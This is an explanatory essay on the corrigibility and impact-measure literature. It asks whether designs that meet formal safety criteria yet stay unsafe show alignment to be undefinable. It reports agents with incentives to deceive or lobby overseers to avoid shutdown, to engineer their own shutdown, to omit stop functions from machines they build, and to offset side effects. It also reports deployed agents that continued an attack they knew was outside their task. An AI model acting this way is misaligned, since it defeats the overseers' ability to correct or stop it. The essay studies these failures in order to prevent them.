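# Do failed formal definitions show that AI alignment cannot be defined, or only that the work is at an early stage?

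## What does it mean for a design to meet a safety definition and still be unsafe?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Some researchers try to define exactly what a safe system would have to do, so that a designer could prove that a particular system does it. Such a definition, called a formal criterion, is a mathematical condition that a design must meet to count as having a safety property.

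Over roughly the past decade, researchers have proposed formal criteria for indifference to shutdown, low impact on the world, and deference to a human who holds an off switch. Other researchers, and sometimes the proposers themselves, then described designs that met a criterion but were unsafe in the way it was meant to prevent. Some people conclude that alignment resists formal definition, while others think the subject is young and its definitions still need work.

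### Agents and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it expects them to lead to. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent usually cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest sum.

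The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with the umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry without the umbrella scores 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected score of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it at home.

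Someone who writes a utility function for a machine therefore has to get the sizes of the numbers right as well as their order. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made a further difficulty central to the subject. For almost any utility function, an agent can score higher if it keeps running than if someone shuts it down, so a maximizer has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. Such an agent lacks what the paper calls corrigibility, the disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

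### From a wish to a formal criterion

People usually first describe safety properties in ordinary language. Cryptographers, who study how to keep messages secret and authentic in the face of an adversary, have decades of practice in turning such descriptions into mathematics. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, gives a simple example in which the goal is a program that produces random-looking bits. Rogaway first specifies the type of object, defining a pseudorandom generator as a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string. This requires only that the output be longer than the seed, so a function that returns two hundred zeros for every seed qualifies, even though its output doesn't look random.

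The requirement comes from a game. A second program, the distinguisher, receives strings and must classify each as coming from the generator or from a truly random source. Its score is the probability that it outputs "generator" when the string comes from the generator, minus the probability that it outputs "generator" when the string comes from the random source. A generator is good to the extent that no program with a reasonable amount of computing time can score much above zero. The all-zeros function fails badly, because a distinguisher that outputs "generator" whenever it receives two hundred zeros scores 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, almost the maximum of 1.

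Soares and colleagues took the wish for a machine that accepts correction down a similar path. They narrowed it to one form of correction, a shutdown button, and to a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They then listed five conditions on the agent's utility function. It must

- give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
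- give it no reason to prevent the press;
- give it no reason to cause the press;
- give it reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise leave it pursuing its ordinary task.

Within the model, "no reason to prevent the press" becomes a question about which of two actions has the higher expected utility, which a mathematician can settle. But each narrowing can leave out part of what was originally wanted. Soares and colleagues said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves, and they offered the five conditions as a minimum.

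A website that wants its users to have hard-to-guess passwords might require at least twelve characters. The password "aaaaaaaaaaaa" is easy to guess, but software that enforces the rule correctly will accept it because the rule checks only length. In a criterion-satisfying failure like this one, a design meets the formal criterion but lacks the safety property the criterion was meant to capture.

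*Strength of Passwords*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a real case. Many sites require a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and a user who would have chosen "password" is then quite likely to choose "Password1!". To address this, NIST recommends a minimum length and a blocklist of common passwords. That is an improvement, but no rule about the password itself helps a user who types it into a fraudulent site.

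Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is a much closer definition of "hard to guess" than any character count. But as NIST notes, the entropy of passwords people choose themselves is hard to estimate, so in practice sites use conditions they can check instead. A criterion can therefore fail because nobody has found the right condition, or because the right condition is too hard to check and someone has substituted an easier one.

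### Where a guarantee can break

Many proven guarantees in cryptography have failed for reasons unrelated to definitions. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security guarantee into four parts: the description of the system, the definition of security, the assumptions, and the proof. It gives examples of failures in each.

| Part | A case where it broke | What the case is evidence about |
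|---|---|---|
| Description | A proof for Bluetooth pairing covered a version that authenticated both coordinates of the exchanged values; real devices authenticated one, and attackers altered the other | Whether the proof covered the real system |
| Definition | Some digital signature schemes meet the standard definition of security and still let an attacker claim another person's signature | Whether the definition captures the property |
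| Assumptions | Designers built protocols on the supposed difficulty of certain problems about "multilinear maps"; other researchers showed four versions of the assumption to be false | Whether a particular problem is hard |
| Proof | The encryption scheme OCB2, published in 2004 with a security proof, became an international standard in 2009; in 2018 researchers found practical attacks that invalidated the guarantee | Whether the reasoning was correct |

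Only the signature case bears on whether a property can be defined. The standard definition, from 1984, requires that an attacker be unable to forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of the attacker's choice. Koblitz and Menezes imagine an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Alice's number wins, but before she collects, Bob constructs his own key, under which her signature also checks out as his, and claims the prize. This isn't forgery under the definition, so Alice can lose her money even if the description of the scheme is accurate, its assumptions are true and its proof is valid. With Bluetooth, multilinear maps or OCB2, one can look for a repair (describe the real device, find a sounder assumption, correct the proof or the scheme) and keep the same idea of what security means. To rule out Bob's trick, one needs a different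 idea of what a signature is for. Part of what went wrong is that people later came to want more from signatures, since nobody in 1984 was thinking about online lotteries.

In real cases, it is not always clear whether the definition or the description of the system was at fault. Koblitz and Menezes classify a series of attacks on the protocols that protect web traffic under "inadequate definitions". But an early proof had left out the filler that the real protocol adds to messages, and one could as easily call that a bad description. Alignment has the same problem. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can already specify what a safe shutdown consists of, and they admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic. If an agent built to their five conditions did damage while shutting down, that assumption would be at least partly at fault. We have to rule out this kind of explanation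 before we can treat an alignment failure as evidence about whether alignment can be defined.

### How this differs from gaming a reward

An unsafe design that meets a safety definition resembles a more familiar failure, in which a system trained or evolved to score well does so in a way its developers never intended. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of its solutions instead used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects more recent examples. Language models learn from human preference data or written principles, which only imperfectly represent what people want. The paper cites experiments in which optimizing such a substitute more strongly first improved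 results on the real objective and then made them worse.

In both the oscillator and password examples, something satisfies the letter of a specification but not its spirit. The examples differ in what the specification was claimed to be. A training reward is normally a convenience, and few developers would offer one as a definition of safe behaviour, whereas a formal criterion is proposed as at least part of what safety is. A critic can also show that a formal criterion fails by constructing an unsafe design on paper that satisfies it, without training or building anything. An exploited reward shows that the particular reward was a poor one, but that seems weak evidence about whether a careful definition exists.

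Some deployed systems fail by acting against the intent of a task even when they recognize that intent. Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents recognized that the attack was outside what their task intended, but continued anyway. A more precise definition of the task would probably not have stopped them.

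### Two readings of the record

The resistance reading holds that alignment cannot be captured by formal definitions, because designs have repeatedly met a formal criterion and still been unsafe. A formula settles in advance which features of a situation count, and a capable agent can exploit the others. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent penalized for deception, which would search for exotic ways to influence its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the formula's notion of "deception". On this reading, a patch blocks one route but leaves the agent's motive in place, so later definitions should be expected to fail much as earlier ones did. Published statements usually make weaker claims. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Raemon (2025) recalls a draft passage from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, which gave the intuitions gained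 from such attempts as the real reason for the institute's strong confidence that the problem is hard, not that it is impossible. *The Specification Trap* (2025) blames specifications that stay fixed, and accepts that values can have a formal representation. Großmann does call alignment "not well defined", but mainly because human values conflict and change, which is a separate argument from the record of failed criteria.

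On the immaturity reading, the same record is normal for the early history of a definition. Someone states a condition, a critic finds an unsafe design that meets it, and the next author uses the counterexample to see what to add. Rogaway, who helped to write several of cryptography's definitions, expected first attempts at complicated ones to contain "sub-optimal choices, unexpected consequences, or outright bugs", and expected people to clean up the definitions that mattered. Soares and colleagues similarly wrote that their own attempts would "fail in enlightening ways". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that corrigibility, if it is a useful concept, "has definitely not been pinned down yet". In the forum thread *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, one participant estimated that meetings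 at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, had included perhaps five hours of work on definitions of corrigibility, and doubted that failing in so little time was much evidence of difficulty.

Much practical work depends on which reading is right. If the definitions are merely immature, researchers should keep refining them, as Nayebi (2026) does by restating the five conditions as a more modest target than the whole of human morality. Other programmes need that work to succeed, including one Großmann discusses, Guaranteed Safe AI, which would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. If no specification captures the property people care about, the verifier will certify some other property.

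Another option is to change the safety definition. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks only that an agent comply with shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since it might be good for an agent whose actions are leading to catastrophe to encourage its shutdown.

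If neither refining the definition nor choosing a new target works, assurance has to come from something other than a definition. Großmann recommends continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect society, and institutions that can absorb failures and adapt. Cryptographers already combine formal proofs with other defenses. Koblitz and Menezes think it "hopeless" to look for a formal model of every side-channel attack, which reads secrets from a device's timing or power consumption, and they see no choice there but ad hoc countermeasures. They still value proofs for ruling out other kinds of attack. Alignment could end up similarly divided, with sound definitions for some safety properties and reliance on monitoring and engineering practice for others.

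## How did utility indifference meet its criterion and still fail?

The shutdown problem is the task of building an agent that meets the five shutdown conditions. The entry *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, credits Stuart Armstrong with the first technical proposal for solving it. He proposed adjusting the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same value whether or not the shutdown happens. The agent then has no reason to resist the shutdown or to cause it.

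### Armstrong's proof

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives if it misbehaves. This gives little protection, because a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. The designers could make the AI value its own destruction as highly as a successful defection. But they would have to know how much the AI values defection, and if they knew that, they could set the value of defection to zero.

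Armstrong therefore wanted an adjustment that works on a utility function nobody understands. The adjustment relies on a chance event X, ideally a quantum measurement, with two outcomes whose odds the AI cannot change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the set-up as a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where X either lets the signal through (X = 1) or blocks it (X = 0).

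The next step is to sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where the signal gets through and U₀ the average where it doesn't. The new utility function v leaves the blocked worlds alone, and for every world w where the signal gets through it sets

v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀

If a group of worlds is worth 100 on average without a shutdown and 0 with one, utility indifference adds 100 to every shutdown world in it. With such corrections, the two averages match in every group. Armstrong proved that the AI therefore makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X = 1. The designers can then make the signal almost certain to get through, and the AI still gains nothing by changing that probability.

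The theorem covers only X. Armstrong warned in 2010 that an AI which redesigns itself might undermine the adjustment, for instance by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never comes up. In 2015 he added that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, applied indifference to the button press. The agent in their three-step model has two utility functions: Uₙ, which scores its normal task and may contain mistakes, and Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use Uₛ if somebody presses the button and Uₙ otherwise.

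Suppose completing the task is worth 100, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves them alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If deceiving them would cut the chance of a press to 10% but reduce the task's value to 99, its expected utility is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 20 = 91.1, so it deceives them. Raising the shutdown reward to 200 reverses the incentive. Leaving the programmers alone now has an expected utility of 150, while deceiving them to raise the chance of a press to 90% has an expected utility of 189.9. Soares and colleagues proved that, for any such manipulative action, a low enough shutdown reward gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, and a high enough one gives it an incentive to cause the press. An agent that has an incentive to be shut down but cannot reach its own button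 might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

In the simplest version of the model, a reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives. But designers may not know the right reward when they build the agent, and it changes over time. For example, an agent that starts with neither incentive and then wins the lottery has a lot to lose from a shutdown.

### The correction term

The remedy was to let the agent's own expectations set the balance. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is Uₙ. If somebody does, its utility is Uₛ + f(a₁), where a₁ is the agent's first action and

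f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

E stands for expected value, and the terms after the bar are what the agent takes as given. The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. By the time the button is pressed, the first action is in the past, so no later choice can change f. The agent therefore maximizes Uₛ by shutting down (Theorem 3).

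Theorem 4 is the indifference result. Before its first action, the agent calculates what it expects if the button is pressed. It expects to receive Uₛ, to lose the expected value of Uₛ, and to receive the expected value of Uₙ without a press. The first two cancel, leaving exactly what it expects if nobody presses. Since both branches are worth the same, the probability of a press doesn't affect the calculation, and the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to change it. In the example above, leaving the programmers alone is now worth 100 whether or not they press, and deceiving them is worth 99.

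The design provably meets this formal criterion, but Soares and colleagues then found two ways the agent is still unsafe.

### Machines without a stop function

The first concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy construction machinery. It can include a function that safely stops the machines when somebody presses the button, or leave it out and save a little time.

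| | Without a stop function | With a stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Uₙ if nobody presses | 100 | 99.9 |
| Expected Uₛ if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction term f | 1,100 | 99.9 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99.9 |

The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of Theorem 6, in which the agent prefers the first option however small the saving and however large the damage. Whatever penalty Uₛ assigns to runaway machinery, the correction term cancels all of it. Arbital credits this line of objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both co-wrote the 2015 paper, and gives a rule of thumb with it, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

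For the same reason, the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its own code. It therefore fails the fourth of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set.

### Managing the news

In the second failure, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

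Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. By Theorem 4, building the arm is worth the score the agent expects given that the button stays unpressed. The arm presses the button if the coin lands tails, so once the arm is in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, and the agent builds it. If the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and the correction term compensates it as though it had won.

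The agent would even give up almost 5 for the arm. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the theorem measures every cost on the assumption that nobody presses the button, and the arm changes which worlds fit that assumption. Although the agent is indifferent to how likely a press is, its choices depend heavily on the circumstances in which a press happens.

A coin and an arm are harmless, but on a larger scale the agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in every case but the best. If it could not reach its shutdown button, it could commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. If it expected the programmers to shut it down after news it considers very good, it would have an incentive to change the programmers. The agent therefore fails the second and third desiderata, which forbid incentives to prevent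 or cause a button press, even though it satisfies a theorem that seems to guarantee both.

Both failures occur because indifference to the probability of a button press is a weaker property than the one the designers wanted. Neither comes from a faulty proof or a false assumption about the world.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent treats "the button stays unpressed" as evidence about the coin, and they suggested that it should instead consider what would have happened without a press. They were less hopeful about the shutdown machinery, because compensating the agent for value it destroys seemed "fairly central" to the balancing technique. They also saw a tension between their fourth and fifth desiderata. Under the fifth, the agent must maximize Uₙ as long as nobody presses the button, and a strict maximizer of Uₙ devotes no resources to stop functions.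 The fourth requires it to devote some, but does not specify how much. The agent shouldn't preserve these functions "at all costs" either, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Repairs to the conditioning

Armstrong's own 2015 design avoids the coin problem by keeping the random event on the wire that carries the signal. The design is meant to change an agent's goals from u to v, with shutdown as a special case. When the signal arrives, the new utility function is v, minus the expected value of v given that the change goes through, plus the expected value of u given that the signal fails. The compensation therefore depends on a failure that happens after the press. If an arm presses the button after tails, the agent receives the value of a world in which the coin landed tails and the signal failed. That value is 0, so the agent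 gains nothing by using the arm.

The drawback is that the agent behaves as though the signal will always fail. It would accept a bet that pays a penny if the signal fails and loses a fortune if the signal gets through. Soares and colleagues objected that such an agent acts on what amount to incorrect beliefs and takes bad gambles. Armstrong conceded that the agent would sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny gain now, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug".

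Soares and colleagues also credited this version with avoiding the machinery problem, which is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's paper. A lemma in that paper shows that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only the value of v, and a missing stop function affects only that value. A footnote lists subagents without the updating mechanism among the unresolved issues, perhaps fixable with "a small tweak". Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tested a cruder form of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the button state. That agent could still have reason to avoid the button, or to turn itself into an agent without one.

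Other researchers tried to change how the agent reasons about the press. One idea recorded on Arbital gives the two utility functions fixed weights, say 75% for Uₙ and 25% for Uₛ, whatever the real probability of a press. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, then acts as though it had cut the risk to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the assumed probability to match the true one, but there may be no action for which it does. Tying the button to the asteroid makes a press 99% likely, so the opposite arrangement looks better. Switching to that makes a press unlikely again, and the cycle repeats. A further version cuts the causal links between the button and everything that leads up to it. Arbital reports only a suspicion that this agent would misbehave, because it might assign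 almost no probability to the world it is in.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, worked out the counterfactual approach more fully. Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. It gains a point for each drink it serves to a wearer and loses a point if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, catches a wrong wristband. Judging age honestly earns it about 0.5 points per guest, and giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99. To stop the robot from giving everybody a wristband, the designers can replace the question "does this guest have a wristband?" with "would this guest have one if the robot always checked ID?" Nothing the robot does can change the answer to the second question, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then serves only guests it believes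 to be adults.

A shutdown button could work the same way, with the agent's goal depending on whether the programmers would press it if the agent followed some default policy. Building an arm would then be pointless. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't help people control the agent in the actual world, which is presumably the purpose of a shutdown button. They offer two other methods that do respond to actual events. One bases the reward on cases the agent cannot influence, such as guests whom a human checks at random.

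The other is a corrective reward much like Armstrong's, and they prove that it moves an agent smoothly from one goal to the next. They also admit that it "isn't stable", since an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Shrinking one of its terms by a small fraction might give the agent a reason to keep it, but the agent would then no longer be exactly indifferent.

### Holtman's constructions

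The most detailed repair is in Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), which first appeared in 2019. Holtman claims that the agent it describes satisfies all five desiderata and a sixth, which requires the agent to maintain the equipment it will need to shut down successfully.

The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It gains 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until the public presses a button, by default after step six. After the press, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the freed resources to lobby to change when the button is pressed. Without a correction term, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect, and with enough influence it prevents the press altogether. Holtman's correction term, like the earlier ones, adds the value of carrying on to the agent's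 score and subtracts the value of switching. But it calculates both values from the state of the world at the moment of the press, without conditioning on nobody pressing the button. With this term, the agent did no lobbying at any level of influence Holtman tried.

Dropping that condition also removes a technical defect. If the agent is certain that a press is coming, "the expected value given no press" is undefined, for the same reason that division by zero is. The change also solves much of the coin problem. When Holtman simulated a gamble with the arm attached, the agent from the 2015 paper took it even with a 30% chance of winning, whereas the new agent declined unless the chance was at least 50%. At good odds the new agent still gambled, and the arm still pressed the button after a loss, which Holtman counts as a failure of the third desideratum. His answer is to make sure that building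 an arm requires the agent to use up real resources.

Holtman also changed the model of the agent. In the 2015 model, the utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world and proved that, under certain conditions, the agent has an incentive to preserve it, including the part that governs shutdown. That helps with successors and self-modification, but separate machines are harder. With the correction term alone, the agent was indifferent about whether a second assembly line would obey a stop signal, much as Theorem 6 would suggest. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state in which an agent following the shutdown goal could not reach a minimum score, and the agent built a line that it could stop.

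The support for the six desiderata is uneven:

| Desideratum | What Holtman relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Proof, under stated constraints on the world |
| 2 and 3. No incentive to prevent or cause a press | Physical and cryptographic measures that make tampering expensive, and a normal task that gives no separate reason to touch the button |
| 4. Subagents and successors also obey | Proof of an incentive to preserve the reward function; simulations for machines on the main task; an assumed incentive for the rest |
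| 5. Otherwise do the normal task | Proof, under the same constraints |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown needs | The penalty term, if the world is not too hostile |

The assumed incentive in the fourth row matters most. A machine that makes only petrol engines adds nothing to the count of petrol cars, so the shutdown goal does not penalize it, and none of the simulated agents had a reason to give it a stop function. Holtman expects a capable agent would usually keep its machines controllable anyway, because it might want to redirect them. This seems plausible, but it only keeps the machines under the agent's control. Whether the agent then stops them depends on how well Uₛ describes stopping, and Holtman agrees with Soares and colleagues that writing a good Uₛ is a difficult open problem.

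The constraints matter too. One requires that the agent be able to keep its reward function intact. In a simulation where a visitor offers extra petrol cars in exchange for deleting the correction term, the agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Another requires that the world treat the agent the same whichever reward function it holds. Holtman couldn't finish his proof without this constraint, so he asked whether the agent could gain by violating it. He found that it could, by building a device that detects an agent with the shutdown goal and then sabotages electric car production. The correction term subtracts the value of an imagined future in which such an agent takes over. The device does its damage only in that future, so the term subtracts less and the agent's total value rises. Holtman then redesigned the term so that the device would have nothing to detect, and the new proof needs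 only the constraint on preserving the reward function.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with a terminal through which people can upload new goals at any time. He proves that the agent always acts as if its current goals will never change and that, if the terminal's signals are suitably isolated, it is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads. Acting as if its goals will never change makes the agent a poor planner. In one simulation, it stops production to build machinery for petrol cars one step before the switch to electric cars, and never uses the machinery.

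The second property doesn't remove every motive to manipulate people, as a small change to the factory example shows. Suppose the public would break into the factory and disable the petrol-car machinery three steps after the agent ignored an upload. When people upload the new goals, the correction term gives the agent the value of an imagined future in which it ignores them. The break-in makes that future less valuable, so the agent can gain by lobbying for a later upload. It lobbied when one lobbying action delayed the upload by between 0.4 and 0.8 time steps. With less influence, it gained more from making cars than from lobbying. With more, the lobbying disappeared again, which Holtman found encouraging. In the middle range, though, the agent provably satisfies the indifference property and still lobbies the people trying to correct it.

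### Was the difficulty a myth?

Holtman has since complained that the 2015 paper launched a "myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He is right that it contains no impossibility theorem. Soares and colleagues proved that one way of combining two utility functions fails, and beyond that said only that perhaps no simple combination of that form would work. They also expected better counterfactual reasoning to solve the coin problem, and it largely has. Holtman now attributes their failure mainly to using a conditional probability where a counterfactual belonged, and no longer fully stands by his earlier view that the model of the agent was part of the cause.

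Holtman's proofs give weaker support to the rest of the complaint. They fully establish only the first and fifth desiderata, which the 2015 agent already met in its simpler model (the fifth only on a generous interpretation). For the desiderata that agent failed, he has a partial proof about successors and some encouraging simulations, and he relies a good deal on engineering and on incentives he expects capable agents to have. He relies on assumption most for the machinery problem, which Soares and colleagues considered the harder of the two. He is open about these limits and doubts that any design can fully remove the incentive to manipulate in every real case. He accepts them mainly because he sees no tractable way to define manipulation directly without leaving loopholes, and he presents the design as one safety layer to combine with others.

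## How did successive impact measures fail, and did each repair hold?

Utility indifference removes one unwanted motive. Researchers who work on impact measures, which are formulas that penalize an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, wanted an agent that leaves alone everything its designers forgot to mention. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase on the shortest path unless somebody thought of the vase in advance, and nobody can think of everything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that the world is already fairly well arranged by human standards, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. This gave researchers a reason to hope for a general rule.

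Most proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each time step and learns to collect as much as it can. They generally have the form

total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world against which the measure compares the agent's effects. The deviation measure d turns the difference into a number, and λ sets how heavily that number counts. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examined the baseline and the deviation measure separately because each can create bad incentives. They preferred penalizing irreversible changes to banning them because some tasks require such changes. A robot can walk around a vase with little extra effort, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking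 eggs, but the reward for the omelette can be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

An agent meets this kind of criterion by doing its task while keeping the penalty low. It can still be unsafe, either by doing damage that the penalty misses or by doing damage in order to reduce the penalty.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. With either of two otherwise successful deviation measures, the agent took the dish off the belt. In this kind of failure, called interference, the agent has a reason to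 prevent irreversible changes that it did not cause.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent pays no penalty for letting it happen. The trouble comes when the task itself is to prevent something. In another of the gridworlds, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose that every step on which the world differs from the baseline costs 2 points, that the agent lifts the vase on step 2, and that a vase put back on the belt is in pieces by step 6. The penalties are invented, but they show the incentive:

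| What the agent does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the vase and leaves it alone | 50 − 19 × 2 = 12 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Lifts the vase, then puts it back to break | 50 − 4 × 2 = 42 | 50 − 2 × 2 = 46 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. Researchers call this offsetting. One of Daniel Filan's fourteen test cases for impact measures is a version that involves people. An agent paints a car pink, and the owner would normally notice and tell everybody online. Neither would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing.

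*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the repair used in the right-hand column, the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent receives one penalty, when it lifts the vase, and can't cancel it later.

This lets delayed effects go unpenalized. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, in mid-air. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage. Both groups of researchers fixed this with inaction rollouts, which simulate the future from the current state and from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the two. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

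Rollouts still leave the agent with no reason to prevent harm that it has set in motion. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of a car on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent brakes. The rollout therefore includes the collision, and the impact measure penalizes the agent for it at the moment of acceleration, whether or not the agent later stops. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking would probably count as a deviation. Filan gives a similar case in which an agent has built a working nuclear plant but not its safety features. The stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to clean up after itself along with its incentive to undo the task.

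Krakovna suggests returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent receives reward in every state where the vase is safe, not just once for lifting it. The agent would then lose future reward if it broke the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is done also has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem", and suggest a causal model that would protect the consequences of reaching the goal while letting the agent undo its other effects. How to extend that model to tasks without a goal state remains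 an open question.

Both the inaction and the stepwise baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. The stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because if the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway. A better default might be "follow the road", but that is specific to driving, and impact measures were attractive because nobody would have to write such rules for each task.

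### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues defined relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

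Here s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states. The sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.)

The worked example for relative reachability has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If both are intact, all four states are reachable. Breaking the first vase leaves only the current state and the state with both broken reachable, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the second as well leaves one reachable state, and the penalty rises to 3/4. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. Because relative reachability ignores gains, the agent can't offset the loss of one state by making another reachable. For example, if only the first vase is broken and the baseline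 has only the second broken, the penalty is still 1/4.

Turner and colleagues generalized this from states to goals. In attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

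PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

task reward − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

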